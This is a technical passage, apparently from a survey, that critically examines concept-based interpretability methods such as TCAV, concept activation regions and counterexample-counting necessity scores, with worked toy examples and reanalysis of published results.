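The experiment supports using TCAV to tell which of two concepts a network relies on more, but it is weaker evidence about necessity. Accuracy without captions shows whether the image concept is sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary would require showing the networks the word "cab" with no cab in the picture. The same accuracy figures do help show whether the caption is necessary, but the close match that Kim and colleagues describe is between those figures and the image concept's score.

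### Adding a little and taking everything away

The derivative describes the effect of adding a very small amount of the concept to an activation that may already contain plenty of it, but necessity depends on the effect of removing all of it. If the head is linear, the sign of the derivative shows whether removal would raise or lower the class score, but the derivative still doesn't measure how far the prediction is from changing.

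In the earlier toy head, the zebra logit is 2s + 6b + 0g, where s, b and g stand for stripes, body and grass. Its slope along the stripes direction is 2 for every photograph, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1. The score is 1 whether the best rival class has a logit of 5, where counterfactual necessity is 0, or 7, where counterfactual necessity is 1.

More generally, if the head is linear, h(z) = w·z + b, its gradient is w everywhere and S(x) = w·v for every input. The score is therefore either 0 or 1, regardless of what the images contain. In the many networks that end in a linear layer, this happens whenever the analyst picks the last hidden layer and takes the derivative of the logit.

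The opposite error needs a head that bends. Let

zebra logit = 8 − 8 × max(0, 1 − s),

with the rival at 5. Networks compute functions like this all the time, because max(0, ·) is the standard operation of a hidden unit. The logit climbs with s until s reaches 1 and is flat from there on. If the zebras in the auditing dataset all have s = 1.5, their logit is 8 and their slope is 0, so the TCAV score is 0. Remove the stripes, and the logit falls to 0 and every image loses its label. Stripes are as necessary as they can be, and the score is the lowest possible, because these images already have more stripes than the head can respond to.

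A TCAV score also leaves out the concept's effect on rival classes. Suppose more stripes raise the zebra logit by 2 per unit and the tiger logit by 3. The derivative of the zebra logit is positive, yet adding stripes moves the prediction towards tiger. This matters for a network Kim and colleagues examined, which grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. They suggest that the score helps to explain the error. But a positive slope for grade 1 means only that the aneurysms raise that grade's logit, and the mistake depends on whether they raise the grade 2 logit by more.

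The derivative of the class probability, unlike that of the logit, also depends on the rival classes. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) defines sensitivity with this derivative. In the zebra and tiger example, suppose stripes have no effect on the horse logit. The slope is then positive for a zebra photograph whose only serious rival is "horse" and negative for one whose only serious rival is "tiger", so even a linear head can produce scores strictly between 0 and 1. The slope still describes only the effect of adding a small amount of the concept.

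### Sufficiency in classifiers of abusive language

A test that adds a concept is closer to a test of sufficiency, and Nejadgholi and colleagues use TCAV this way. Their concept is negative emotion, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. Offensive jokes and stereotypes may contain no negative words, and people also use negative words to describe discrimination against them. A classifier that treats these words as sufficient will flag those people's messages.

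They first measured this without gradients. From an existing test suite they took 140 hateful sentences that describe a group in very negative terms and 140 sentences that object to someone else doing so. They plotted each classifier's accuracy against the decision threshold and subtracted the area under the curve from 1. A classifier that ignores context and gives both kinds of sentence the same range of scores gets 0.5. The classifiers, named after their training data, got 0.41 (Civil Comments), 0.40 (Jigsaw) and 0.50 (TweetEval).

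They then computed gradients on 2,000 tweets collected by searching for common function words. These tweets are mostly not abusive, so the slopes measure how adding a little of the concept affects the model's prediction for ordinary text. By contrast, most of Kim and colleagues' zebra images already contained the concept, stripes. The usual TCAV score was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval. To distinguish them, Nejadgholi and colleagues added a magnitude score, which sums the positive slopes and divides by the number of inputs. This score was 0.04 for Jigsaw, no higher than for random concepts, and 0.15 for TweetEval, where random concepts scored 0.01.

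They repeated both measurements for four separate emotions, with 40 abusive and 40 non-abusive sentences for each:

| Emotion | Civil, sentences | Jigsaw, sentences | TweetEval, sentences | Civil, magnitude | Jigsaw, magnitude | TweetEval, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
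| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree, and both do rank TweetEval highest. But they disagree on the other two classifiers. For every emotion, Civil Comments does worse than Jigsaw on the sentences but has a smaller magnitude. On anger, Civil Comments does nearly as badly as TweetEval on the sentences, but its magnitude is about an eighth of TweetEval's.

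One possible reason is that magnitudes from different networks have no common scale. Doubling every logit in a network doubles the magnitude score without changing any predicted label. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against reading the scores as absolute values and do not offer them as a test of necessity. For that, they point to experiments that remove a feature from the representation and examine the effect on the predictions.

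### The theorem that TCAV measures necessity

Feng and colleagues' theorem assumes that the chosen layer is the last one before the output, that every activation z has length one, and that the network predicts the class when w·z > θ. Here w is the class direction, also of length one, and θ is a threshold. The concept reading for an input x is c(x) = z·v, the cosine of the angle between its activation z and the concept vector v. Their continuous TCAV score is the average slope over the inputs predicted as the class, rather than the share of slopes that are positive. Because w·z is linear in z, every slope equals w·v, and so does the average.

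The theorem compares this score with the average concept reading over the predicted positives, a relative of co-occurrence necessity that Feng and colleagues take as their measure of necessity. For an error ε between 0 and 1, the two differ by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

θ ≥ 1 − ε²/8

and that the analyst has at least 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² labelled examples.

The proof rests on the threshold. If the network predicts the class for an input, then w·z > 1 − ε²/8. Since both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is

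‖z − w‖² = 2 − 2w·z < ε²/4,

so z lies within ε/2 of w. The concept reading z·v and the slope w·v then differ by |(z − w)·v|, which is at most the length of z − w and therefore less than ε/2. In short, every predicted positive has almost the same activation as the class direction itself, so it makes little difference whether one measures the concept in z or in w.

Feng and colleagues allow another ε/2 for sampling error, which determines the number of examples required. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 600. This sampling step is unnecessary because each reading is within ε/2 of the same constant, w·v, so their true average must be too.

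The threshold condition is strict. For an error of 0.1, θ must be at least 0.99875, which means that every input predicted as the class has an activation within about 3 degrees of w. Even an error of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, raises this limit only to about 14 degrees. Under the 3-degree limit, the activations of any two zebra photographs are less than 6 degrees apart, and their readings on any concept differ by less than 0.1. A class in which half the zebras show stripes and the other half only a mane could not meet the condition if the layer's activations differed clearly between the two groups. The theorem therefore covers only classes whose members all have activations in nearly the same direction.

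With a wider cone, the average stripes reading can be high even when the slope is zero. In two dimensions, let w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and θ = 0.5, and let every zebra photograph have the activation (0.6, 0.8). The network predicts "zebra" for all of them, since 0.6 exceeds 0.5. The average stripes reading is 0.8, but the slope is w·v = 0. The slope is the better test of necessity here, because the head does not use the second coordinate, so changing it alone cannot affect the label.

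The theorem also doesn't cover the original TCAV score, which is the share of inputs with a positive slope. If w·v is 0.01, the continuous score is 0.01, but the original score is 1.

Even where all the conditions hold, the result does not concern counterfactual necessity. If θ = 0.99875 and a concept has w·v = 0.1, the theorem puts the average reading near 0.1, which makes the concept look unimportant. Removing the concept by deleting the part of each activation that lies along v leaves only a part at right angles to v. Every such direction is at least 5.7 degrees from w, outside the 3-degree cone, so every input loses the class and counterfactual necessity for this edit is 1. This happens because the threshold is so strict that removing almost any direction that overlaps with w loses the class.

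### When more random pictures do not help

A TCAV score also depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study how much the concept vector varies as the number N of random examples grows and the concept examples stay fixed. They define this variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. For vectors from logistic regression, and under mild conditions on the activations, they prove that the variability falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of random examples halves it. Their experiments confirmed this rate for N from 10 to 300 on image, text, tabular and combined image-text models.

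In most settings, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the vectors became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline points, inputs whose slope along the final concept vector is zero or close to it.

In the toy head, the slope along the exact grass direction is 0, but an estimated grass vector always tilts slightly towards or away from the body direction, which has a weight of 6. A tilt towards it makes the slope positive for every photograph and the score 1, while a tilt away makes the score 0. More random pictures shrink the tilt but don't make either sign more likely, so the score for this irrelevant concept keeps jumping between 0 and 1. If the true slope is small but nonzero, the sign does settle once N is large enough.

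Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means (the pattern CAV) with as many random examples as possible if the analyst wants a stable vector. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average of s independent scores falls as 1/s. This supports Kim and colleagues' practice of repeated runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second recommendation. Splitting a fixed budget leaves fewer examples for each vector, so each vector is noisier and the average score drifts towards 0.5. They propose to use all the examples for a single vector and to replace the hard vote, 1 for a positive slope and 0 otherwise, with a smooth one:

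vote(x) = Φ(α S(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The vote is 0.5 at a slope of zero and approaches 0 or 1 as the slope moves away from it. A large α brings back ordinary TCAV.

Two settings for α follow from assuming that the estimated slope for one input is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Setting α = √N/σ makes the vote equal to the probability that the true slope is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for either sign. Setting α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ gives the same expected vote as averaging s separate runs, without doing those runs. The score for a whole class is the average of its inputs' votes, with the noise estimated separately for each input.

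Their formulas let us compare the options. The table assumes one input, a budget of 400 examples and, where applicable, five runs of 80 examples each. The neutral concept has μ = 0 and the weakly positive one has μ = 0.1σ.

| Method | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Weakly positive: mean | Weakly positive: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, hard vote | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
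| Average of five runs | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Smooth vote matched to five runs | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| Smooth vote as a probability | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting the budget cuts the variance to a fifth for the neutral concept, the case Wenkmann and Garreau had in mind. For the weakly positive concept, splitting gives a worse result, with a mean further from 1 and a higher variance. The matched smooth vote has a lower variance than the five runs in both columns. On this model, Schnoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger, provided the analyst can estimate the noise well.

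The experiment used a bird-species classifier, with ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the vectors for each setting. The matched version closely tracked the average of five runs and had the lowest variance of the four methods. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

Smoothing does not stop the score from depending on how the reference vector is built. In the same experiment, Schnoor and colleagues built one reference vector from all birds with and without an attribute, and another from comparisons within each species. The share of positive slopes could differ considerably between the two, because the first vector partly reflects which species tend to have the attribute. The smooth vote also measures confidence about the slope's sign. As N grows, the probability version approaches 1 for any positive slope, however slight, so a concept that barely changes the logit can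 score near 1.

### Altered concept pictures

Random sampling can distort a TCAV score by accident, but someone can also change the score on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) alter only the striped pictures that define the concept, leaving the network and the zebra photographs unchanged. They move each striped picture's activation towards the average activation of 1,000 unrelated images. No pixel value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255, so the alteration is hard to see. The classifier trained on the altered pictures then produces a vector that no longer represents stripes.

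Their score is the average slope over the images that the network predicts as zebras. Before the attack, stripes scored 0.69 at one layer and 0.90 at the next. Attacks aimed at each layer lowered these scores to 0.29 and 0.39. Brown and Kvinge also made "corgi" look important for the class "honeycomb" by moving pictures of corgis towards the average activation of honeycomb textures. Alterations designed on one network also lowered the stripes score at nearly every layer tested in two networks of different design, so an attacker may not need access to the model being audited.

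Such an attack doesn't change the label the network gives any photograph, so it doesn't change what the network needs for "zebra". An auditor who downloads a shared set of concept pictures has to trust whoever assembled it. Honest errors can have a similar but smaller effect. Adding random noise to the striped pictures lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer, but made little difference at the other three.

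Kim and colleagues suggest that TCAV scores could help detect attacks on a network. They altered a noise image and a photograph of something other than a zebra until the network labelled both "zebra" with at least 99% confidence. The distribution of TCAV scores for these images differed from that for real zebras, so an unusual pattern of scores might indicate an attack.

### Regions in place of directions

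All these versions of TCAV assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a network need not arrange concepts this way, because it is trained to separate classes, without concept labels. Their example has four classes, which can be placed at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear head can recognise every class. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the unstriped ones (lions and cows). The difference of means also fails to give a direction, because both groups average to (0, 0).

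*Concept Activation Regions* replaces the concept activation vector with a region of activation space. A classifier compares a new activation with those of the positive and negative examples, giving more weight to nearby ones. The region is where the positive examples outweigh the negative ones. It can consist of separate patches, such as one around tigers and another around zebras for stripes. These classifiers identified concepts substantially more accurately than linear ones, with the largest gains in the later layers. According to the paper, the resulting explanations are also robust to adversarial perturbations and background shifts.

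A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define a new score, TCAR. It is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the region. They compared TCAR and TCAV with the share of examples that human annotators labeled as showing the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV.

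Comparing the scores with concept annotations favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often a concept and a class occur together. It uses a classifier inside the hidden layer and doesn't involve the head. Two networks with the same encoder and different heads therefore get the same TCAR score on the same labelled examples, even if one head uses stripes and the other doesn't. TCAV at least uses the head's gradient. A concept can be present in every member of a class without affecting the logit, so a low correlation with the annotations doesn't prove that TCAV failed at its own task.

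Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example has the same limit. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. Their concepts were the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Doctors compute the grade from two scores given to the tumour tissue, and both scores were among the network's inputs. Classifiers recognised the grades in the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the higher grades were associated with predicted death. Crabbé and van der Schaar infer that the network discovered the grading system on its own, but a layer that merely passed the two scores along would let classifiers recognise the grades just as well.

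## Counting predictions of the class made without the concept

The claim that every zebra prediction comes with stripes is false only if the network predicts "zebra" for an image without stripes. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built a test around such counterexamples. The analyst runs the network on a large set of ordinary inputs, records which ones the network assigns to the class and which contain the concept, and measures how rarely the network predicts the class without the concept. The test doesn't require gradients, edited images, or a concept that corresponds to a single direction in activation space.

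### Two heads on one layer

The concept labels come from the retrained copy of the head, which receives the same activations as the original. Because the copy starts from trained weights, it needs fewer concept examples than a new classifier would. The analyst begins at the last hidden layer, where training takes the least computation, and moves back through the network until the copy detects the concept accurately.

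The auditing dataset needs no labels, since the two heads supply them. Each input gets a class output T and a concept output C, both between 0 and 1. On a plot with C on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical, the counterexamples to "zebra implies stripes" are in the top left corner, where T is high and C is low. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes a counterexample as an input with the concept but not the class, which would refute sufficiency rather than necessity. The example beside it and the later formula, "class and not concept", are both correct. In the example, all zeros are supposed to be red, so a counterexample is an image classified as 0 that is not red.

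Each corner of the plot, when empty, supports a different relation:

| Relation | Claim | Counterexample | With flu as the class and fever as the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | T ⇒ C | Class without concept | Flu prediction, no fever |
| Sufficient | C ⇒ T | Concept without class | Fever, no flu prediction |
| Negative necessary | T ⇒ not C | Class with concept | Flu prediction and fever |
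| Negative sufficient | not C ⇒ T | Neither | No fever, no flu prediction |

### From corners to a score

Since the outputs are probabilities, the corners need borders. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili choose a threshold t and count an input as belonging to the class if T > t. It lacks the concept if 1 − C > t, which is the same as C < 1 − t. They then count three groups of inputs:

- F, the counterexamples, with T > t and C < 1 − t
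- TP, with T > t and C > 1 − t
- TN, with T < t and C < 1 − t

Inputs with the concept but not the class are in none of these groups, because they have no bearing on necessity. The score at threshold t combines an adapted precision and an adapted recall:

precision = TP / (TP + F), recall = TN / (TN + F),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If both heads output only 0 or 1, the precision is co-occurrence necessity, P(c | y), and the recall is the inverse measure, P(not y | not c). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

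A small t makes the test strict. At t = 0.2, an image with a class output of 0.3 counts as a zebra, and it needs a stripes output above 0.8 to avoid being a counterexample. At t = 0.8, a stripes output of 0.2 is enough. The final score is the area under the curve of F1 against t, from t = 0 to t = 1. For the other three relations, the analyst swaps the two outputs or subtracts one or both from 1, then repeats the calculation.

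Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili treat an area above 0.5 as evidence for the relation, below 0.5 as evidence against it, and near 0.5 as a sign of no measurable relation. For the class "physician", they would expect a high necessity score for stethoscopes, a score near 0 for wrenches and 0.5 for skin colour.

### Where the 0.5 baseline comes from

The proof that an unrelated concept scores 0.5 takes four lines. Suppose T and C are independent and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then

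precision = P(C > 1 − t | T > t) = P(C > 1 − t) = t,

recall = P(T < t | C < 1 − t) = P(T < t) = t,

F1 = 2t² / 2t = t,

and the area under the line F1 = t from 0 to 1 is 0.5.

In the first two lines, independence lets us drop the condition, and uniformity makes the remaining probability equal to t. Without uniform outputs, an unrelated concept can get almost any score. Suppose the concept output is 0.95 on 90% of inputs and 0.05 on the rest, while the class output is 0.95 on 10% of inputs and 0.05 on the rest, and the two are independent. For every t between 0.05 and 0.95, the precision is 0.9, because 90% of inputs have a high concept output regardless of their class output. The recall is also 0.9, because 90% of inputs have a low class output regardless of their concept output. F1 is therefore 0.9 over a range of width 0.9, which gives an area of at least 0.81. Under the 0.5 rule, this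 area would count as strong evidence that the class needs the concept, even though the two are independent.

More generally, suppose the outputs are all close to 0 or 1, the concept is present on a share q of inputs and the network predicts the class on a share r. An unrelated concept then scores about

2q(1 − r) / (q + 1 − r).

This is 0.5 if q and r are both one half, but 0.18 if both are 10%.

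Uniform outputs would also limit the score to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is highest when the two heads agree perfectly, so that C = T on every input, because this gives the fewest counterexamples possible at every threshold. For t above 0.5, there are then no counterexamples and F1 is 1. For t below 0.5, every input with outputs between t and 1 − t is a counterexample, and F1 is t/(1 − t). The total area is ln 2. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili report scores from 0.78 to 0.98 as evidence of a relation, so the outputs in those experiments cannot have been uniform, and the proof does not give a baseline for those scores.

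An auditor can estimate the right baseline by shuffling the concept outputs among the inputs and recomputing the area. Shuffling breaks any link between concept and class but doesn't change the values in either set of outputs.

### Coloured digits

In one experiment, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili coloured a standard set of handwritten digits, giving each of the ten digits its own pair of colours. They chose the pairs so that no straight boundary in colour space could separate one pair from another. They then trained AlexNet, an early image network, and examined its third layer. The concept was digit 1's pair of colours, a blue and a red. It scored 0.86 as necessary for class 1 and 0.93 as negative necessary for class 0, meaning that images in those colours should not be classified as 0.

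The 0.86 on the first relation is far above what an unrelated colour pair would score, while the 0.93 on the second is only slightly above, even though it looks stronger when both are compared with 0.5. If the ten digits and ten colour pairs are equally common and the outputs are confident, an unrelated colour pair would score 0.18 on the first relation and 0.90 on the second, where the score is high because 90% of images lack those colours.

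Even the 0.86 does not show that the network used colour. Every 1 in the training data has one of the two colours. On images coloured the same way, a network that recognised digits by shape alone would also assign class 1 only to images in those colours.

### Matched and crossed captions

A second experiment used photographs of dogs and cats, each with a one-word caption written across it at a random angle and size. The caption always named the animal in one version of the data and was a random word in the other. For an AlexNet trained on the matching captions, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as necessary for the class "dog". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili found no tangible relationship between the caption and the class in a network trained on random captions.

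They take this contrast as confirmation that the test detects a causal relationship. But if they tested each network on images captioned like its own training images, the contrast would appear even if neither network responded to captions, because the word "dog" accompanies every dog in the first dataset and not in the second. Networks trained on captioned pictures do not necessarily rely on the captions. Kim and colleagues' networks still recognised cabs after the captions were removed.

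Another of their experiments does separate the two explanations. For the network trained on matching captions, they built an auditing dataset that paired pictures of dogs and cats with both captions, "dog" and "cat", so half of the captions were wrong. The caption "cat" scored 0.96 as negative necessary for the class "dog", against a baseline of about 0.5 for two equally common classes and captions. The network almost never predicted "dog" when the caption read "cat", although many of those pictures showed dogs.

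If the four combinations are equally common, the caption is independent of the picture, so exogeneity holds by design. Tian and Pearl's lower bound then implies that changing the caption to "cat" would remove nearly every "dog" label the network gave to pictures captioned "dog". This causal conclusion is justified by how Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built the dataset, not by the formula for the score.

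Four imaginary networks show how much crossing the captions adds. The table gives a score for how necessary the caption "dog" is for the class "dog", assuming perfect detection and outputs of 0 or 1. Counterfactual necessity here means the share of "dog" predictions on images captioned "dog" that would disappear if the caption changed to "cat".

| The network predicts "dog" if | Score, matched captions | Score, crossed captions | Counterfactual necessity, crossed captions |
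|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a dog | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The caption reads "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is true | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the crossed images, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also computed the slope of the "dog" output in the direction of the caption "cat". It was positive for every image, whether they used a linear concept classifier, as in TCAV, or the copied head. The TCAV score would therefore have been 1, wrongly suggesting that the caption "cat" supports the class "dog", although the two never occurred together in training. The count gave the right direction. Competition between the classes may explain the positive slopes, if the caption raises the output for "cat" even more than the output for "dog".

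The copied head also did better than a linear classifier at an early layer. At the third layer, the caption "cat" should be both negative necessary and negative sufficient for "dog". The copied head gave these relations scores of 0.78 and 0.89. With a linear concept classifier, all four relations had similar scores, so the designed relation did not stand out. The network depended on the caption equally in both cases, so the difference in scores came from how well each classifier detected the caption.

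### The same measure without a hidden layer

Feng and colleagues measure how often the concept accompanies the class without opening the network at all. Human annotators or an image-captioning model supply a concept label c(x), from −1 for absent to 1 for present, and the prediction h(x) is 1 for the class and −1 otherwise. Their measures are

necessity = E[c(x) | h(x) = 1], sufficiency = E[h(x) | c(x) ≥ θ],

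where E is the average and θ is the level at which the concept counts as present. With yes-or-no concept labels, their necessity equals 2P(c | y) − 1, which is co-occurrence necessity rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A concept present in 75% of the class predictions scores 0.5.

Feng and colleagues base these measures on three axioms. A concept's total impact is a sum over examples. Splitting one example into two with the same labels, which share its probability, leaves the total unchanged. An example contributes more when concept and prediction agree. The first two axioms imply that the total has the form

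M = Σ p(x) · s(h(x), c(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the example and s is some function of its two labels. The necessity measure follows after dividing by the frequency of the class. Any measure of this form depends only on how often each pair of labels occurs. It therefore gives the same result for two networks that label a dataset identically for different reasons, whatever function s the analyst chooses.

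The validation experiment used an image classifier with 13 classes from the cat family, such as Persian cat and cheetah. As expected, the concept "cat family" had a high necessity score for these classes, and the concept "wolf" had a low one. Being one of these specific cats also had a high sufficiency score for a prediction in the cat family. But a Persian cat belongs to the cat family by definition, so any accurate classifier would produce these results, even one that recognised Persian cats by the cushions in their photos. The experiment shows that the average scores match the meanings of the words, but it doesn't test what the classifier depends on.

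Feng and colleagues noticed that images which CLIP labelled "bottle" often contained heads, ears and torsos. CLIP compares each image's vector with a text vector for each class, so they subtracted a tenth of the vectors for such irrelevant concepts from the text vectors of ten classes. The F1 score for classification rose from 0.680 to 0.704. This is evidence that the concepts were influencing the predictions, which the count had only suggested.

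Very general concepts can also get high scores easily. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng study P(concept | unit active) as a way to choose names for units inside a network. A unit that responds only to dogs and cats gets a perfect score for both "pet" and "animal". When they doubled the number of inputs labelled with the correct concept by adding the label to random inputs, this score never fell. The ordinary F1 score, which combines P(c | y) with P(y | c), fell for 99.8% of units.

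This is a defect when naming a unit but correct when testing necessity, since every pet is an animal. However, it means that a concept present in every image counts as necessary for every class. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's adapted F1 has the same property despite its name, because its precision and recall are both 1 whenever there are no counterexamples, however general the concept. An auditor should therefore compare P(c | y) with the concept's frequency in the whole dataset.

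### Association and cause

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili say their scores measure the causal relations a network has learned. In the conference version of their paper, they add that if a layer contains a concept the network does not use, the analysis will show that the concept is not involved. The mane-only network is a counterexample, since its necessity score for stripes is perfect on dataset 1.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) groups nonlinear concept classifiers and associations between concepts and classes under "concept detection", which means testing whether a layer retains information about a concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses "necessary" only for a concept whose erasure changes the output. Counting predictions of the class made without the concept involves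 no intervention, but it can still refute a claim of strict necessity.

### Concepts the copied head cannot detect

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also argue that if the copied head cannot learn to detect a concept, the concept cannot have influenced the class. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) make the related but more limited claim that a classifier with the same architecture as part of a network measures how much information that part could extract, which is an upper limit on how much it uses. They built such a classifier for the attention heads of the language model BERT, which combine information from different words. The classifier could extract up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's grammatical structure. Yet none of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled that structure, and Pimentel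 and colleagues leave open whether the model uses it.

An upper limit of zero would show that the head does not respond to the concept separately, but the concept could still influence the class, because the encoder may have used it already. Suppose an encoder passes on a single number, which is 1 if an image has either stripes or grass but not both, and 0 otherwise. The head predicts "zebra" when the number is 1. If half the images have stripes and half have grass, independently, then stripes are equally common among the ones and the zeros, so no classifier could detect stripes from this layer better than chance. Yet every striped image labelled "zebra" would lose that label if the stripes were removed, so the counterfactual necessity of stripes for these images is 1.

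Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili themselves describe a more realistic case, in which the last layer still encodes that a medical instrument is present but might no longer distinguish a stethoscope from other instruments. A stethoscope could then contribute to the prediction "physician" without being separately detectable. Moving back to earlier layers, as they do, helps with this problem but conflicts with the claim that an undetectable concept had no influence.

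### Errors in the concept labels

Even an accurate concept classifier may be detecting something other than the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 objects, such as horses. For each object, they collected images that the classifier wrongly accepted and trained a second classifier with those images as positive examples, so the second "horse" classifier had seen no horses. On real test images, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors for each object were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62.

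A copied head can also learn the features that usually accompany a concept. If most of the striped examples are zebras, it can separate them from the negatives by staying close to the zebra detector it started as. Its output would then agree with the class output, and counterexamples would disappear for a reason unrelated to stripes. A better check is to test the concept classifier on images where the usual accompanying features are missing or reversed. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes this design for language models, weakening, removing or reversing the correlation between a concept and its surroundings at test time.

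Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili found faulty concept labels in their own test of a scene classifier. They used existing concept classifiers from Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), a method that explains a class as a weighted sum of concept directions. The concept classifiers for sheep, cows and elephants all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse racing track. IBD had ranked "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for the class "raft".

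In the same test, they ranked concepts by necessity score and asked three annotators which of the top seven looked relevant to each scene. For soccer fields, the count's top seven were grass, pitch, grandstand, court, person, post and goal, and the majority accepted them all. IBD's list included a telephone booth and an ice rink. Overall, the annotators judged more of the count's concepts relevant than IBD's. But relevance to a person is a poor test of an explanation meant to expose shortcuts, because if the classifier did respond to telephone booths, the annotators would have marked the correct explanation as a mistake.

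Some concepts are hard to detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues compared how easily concepts and scene classes can be learned. They trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts, and for the classes they used the performance of the scene classifier being explained. They scored both with normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones and adjusts for how common the positives are. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than every concept in its explanation, including toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%) and bathtub (11.1%).

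Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, since a network that recognises bathrooms by their toilets must first learn to recognise toilets. This is a reasonable warning but too strong as a rule, because a network could rely on large, clearly visible toilets and still miss those that are small or partly hidden. The practical problem for the counterexample test is that the concept classifier can miss toilets too, which creates false counterexamples. If every image labelled "bathroom" contains a toilet but the classifier detects it in only 60% of them, the measured co-occurrence necessity is 0.6 when the true value is 1.

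### Choosing the inputs

The auditing dataset has to contain enough predictions of the class. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error bounds for scores that match a unit to a concept. Applied to P(c | y), their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value, where n is the number of inputs predicted as the class. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili used 10,000 images for their scene classifier, which has 365 classes. If the predictions were evenly spread, each class would have about 27, and the margin at 95% confidence would be 0.26. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 740 predictions per class, or 270,000 images. The bound also assumes that the images are a random sample from the population of interest, so it gives no assurance about any other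 population.

Changing the population of images can change the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a scene classifier by fitting a weighted sum of concept labels to its predictions on each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The concept vectors also differed between the collections, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 for 32 concepts that linear classifiers could detect well in both. One likely reason is that the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

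Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset similar to the one used to train the network. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also want inputs that the network is likely to receive in use, and warn against filling the dataset with physicians who wear stethoscopes while repairing cars. This is good advice for estimating how often the class and the concept will occur together in practice. But to test whether the network needs the stethoscope, an auditor should include physicians wearing stethoscopes while repairing cars, mechanics wearing stethoscopes, and physicians without them, because typical photographs rarely separate the stethoscope from everything else that suggests a physician.

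## Separating a concept from the concepts it is correlated with

Photographs of physicians typically show both a white coat and a stethoscope. If a network recognises physicians by the coat alone, "stethoscope" will still score highly on any measure that tests concepts one at a time, because the two appear together. Correlated concepts can also have similar vectors. Rane and colleagues describe a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator along the "necktie" vector also adds facial hair such as a moustache.

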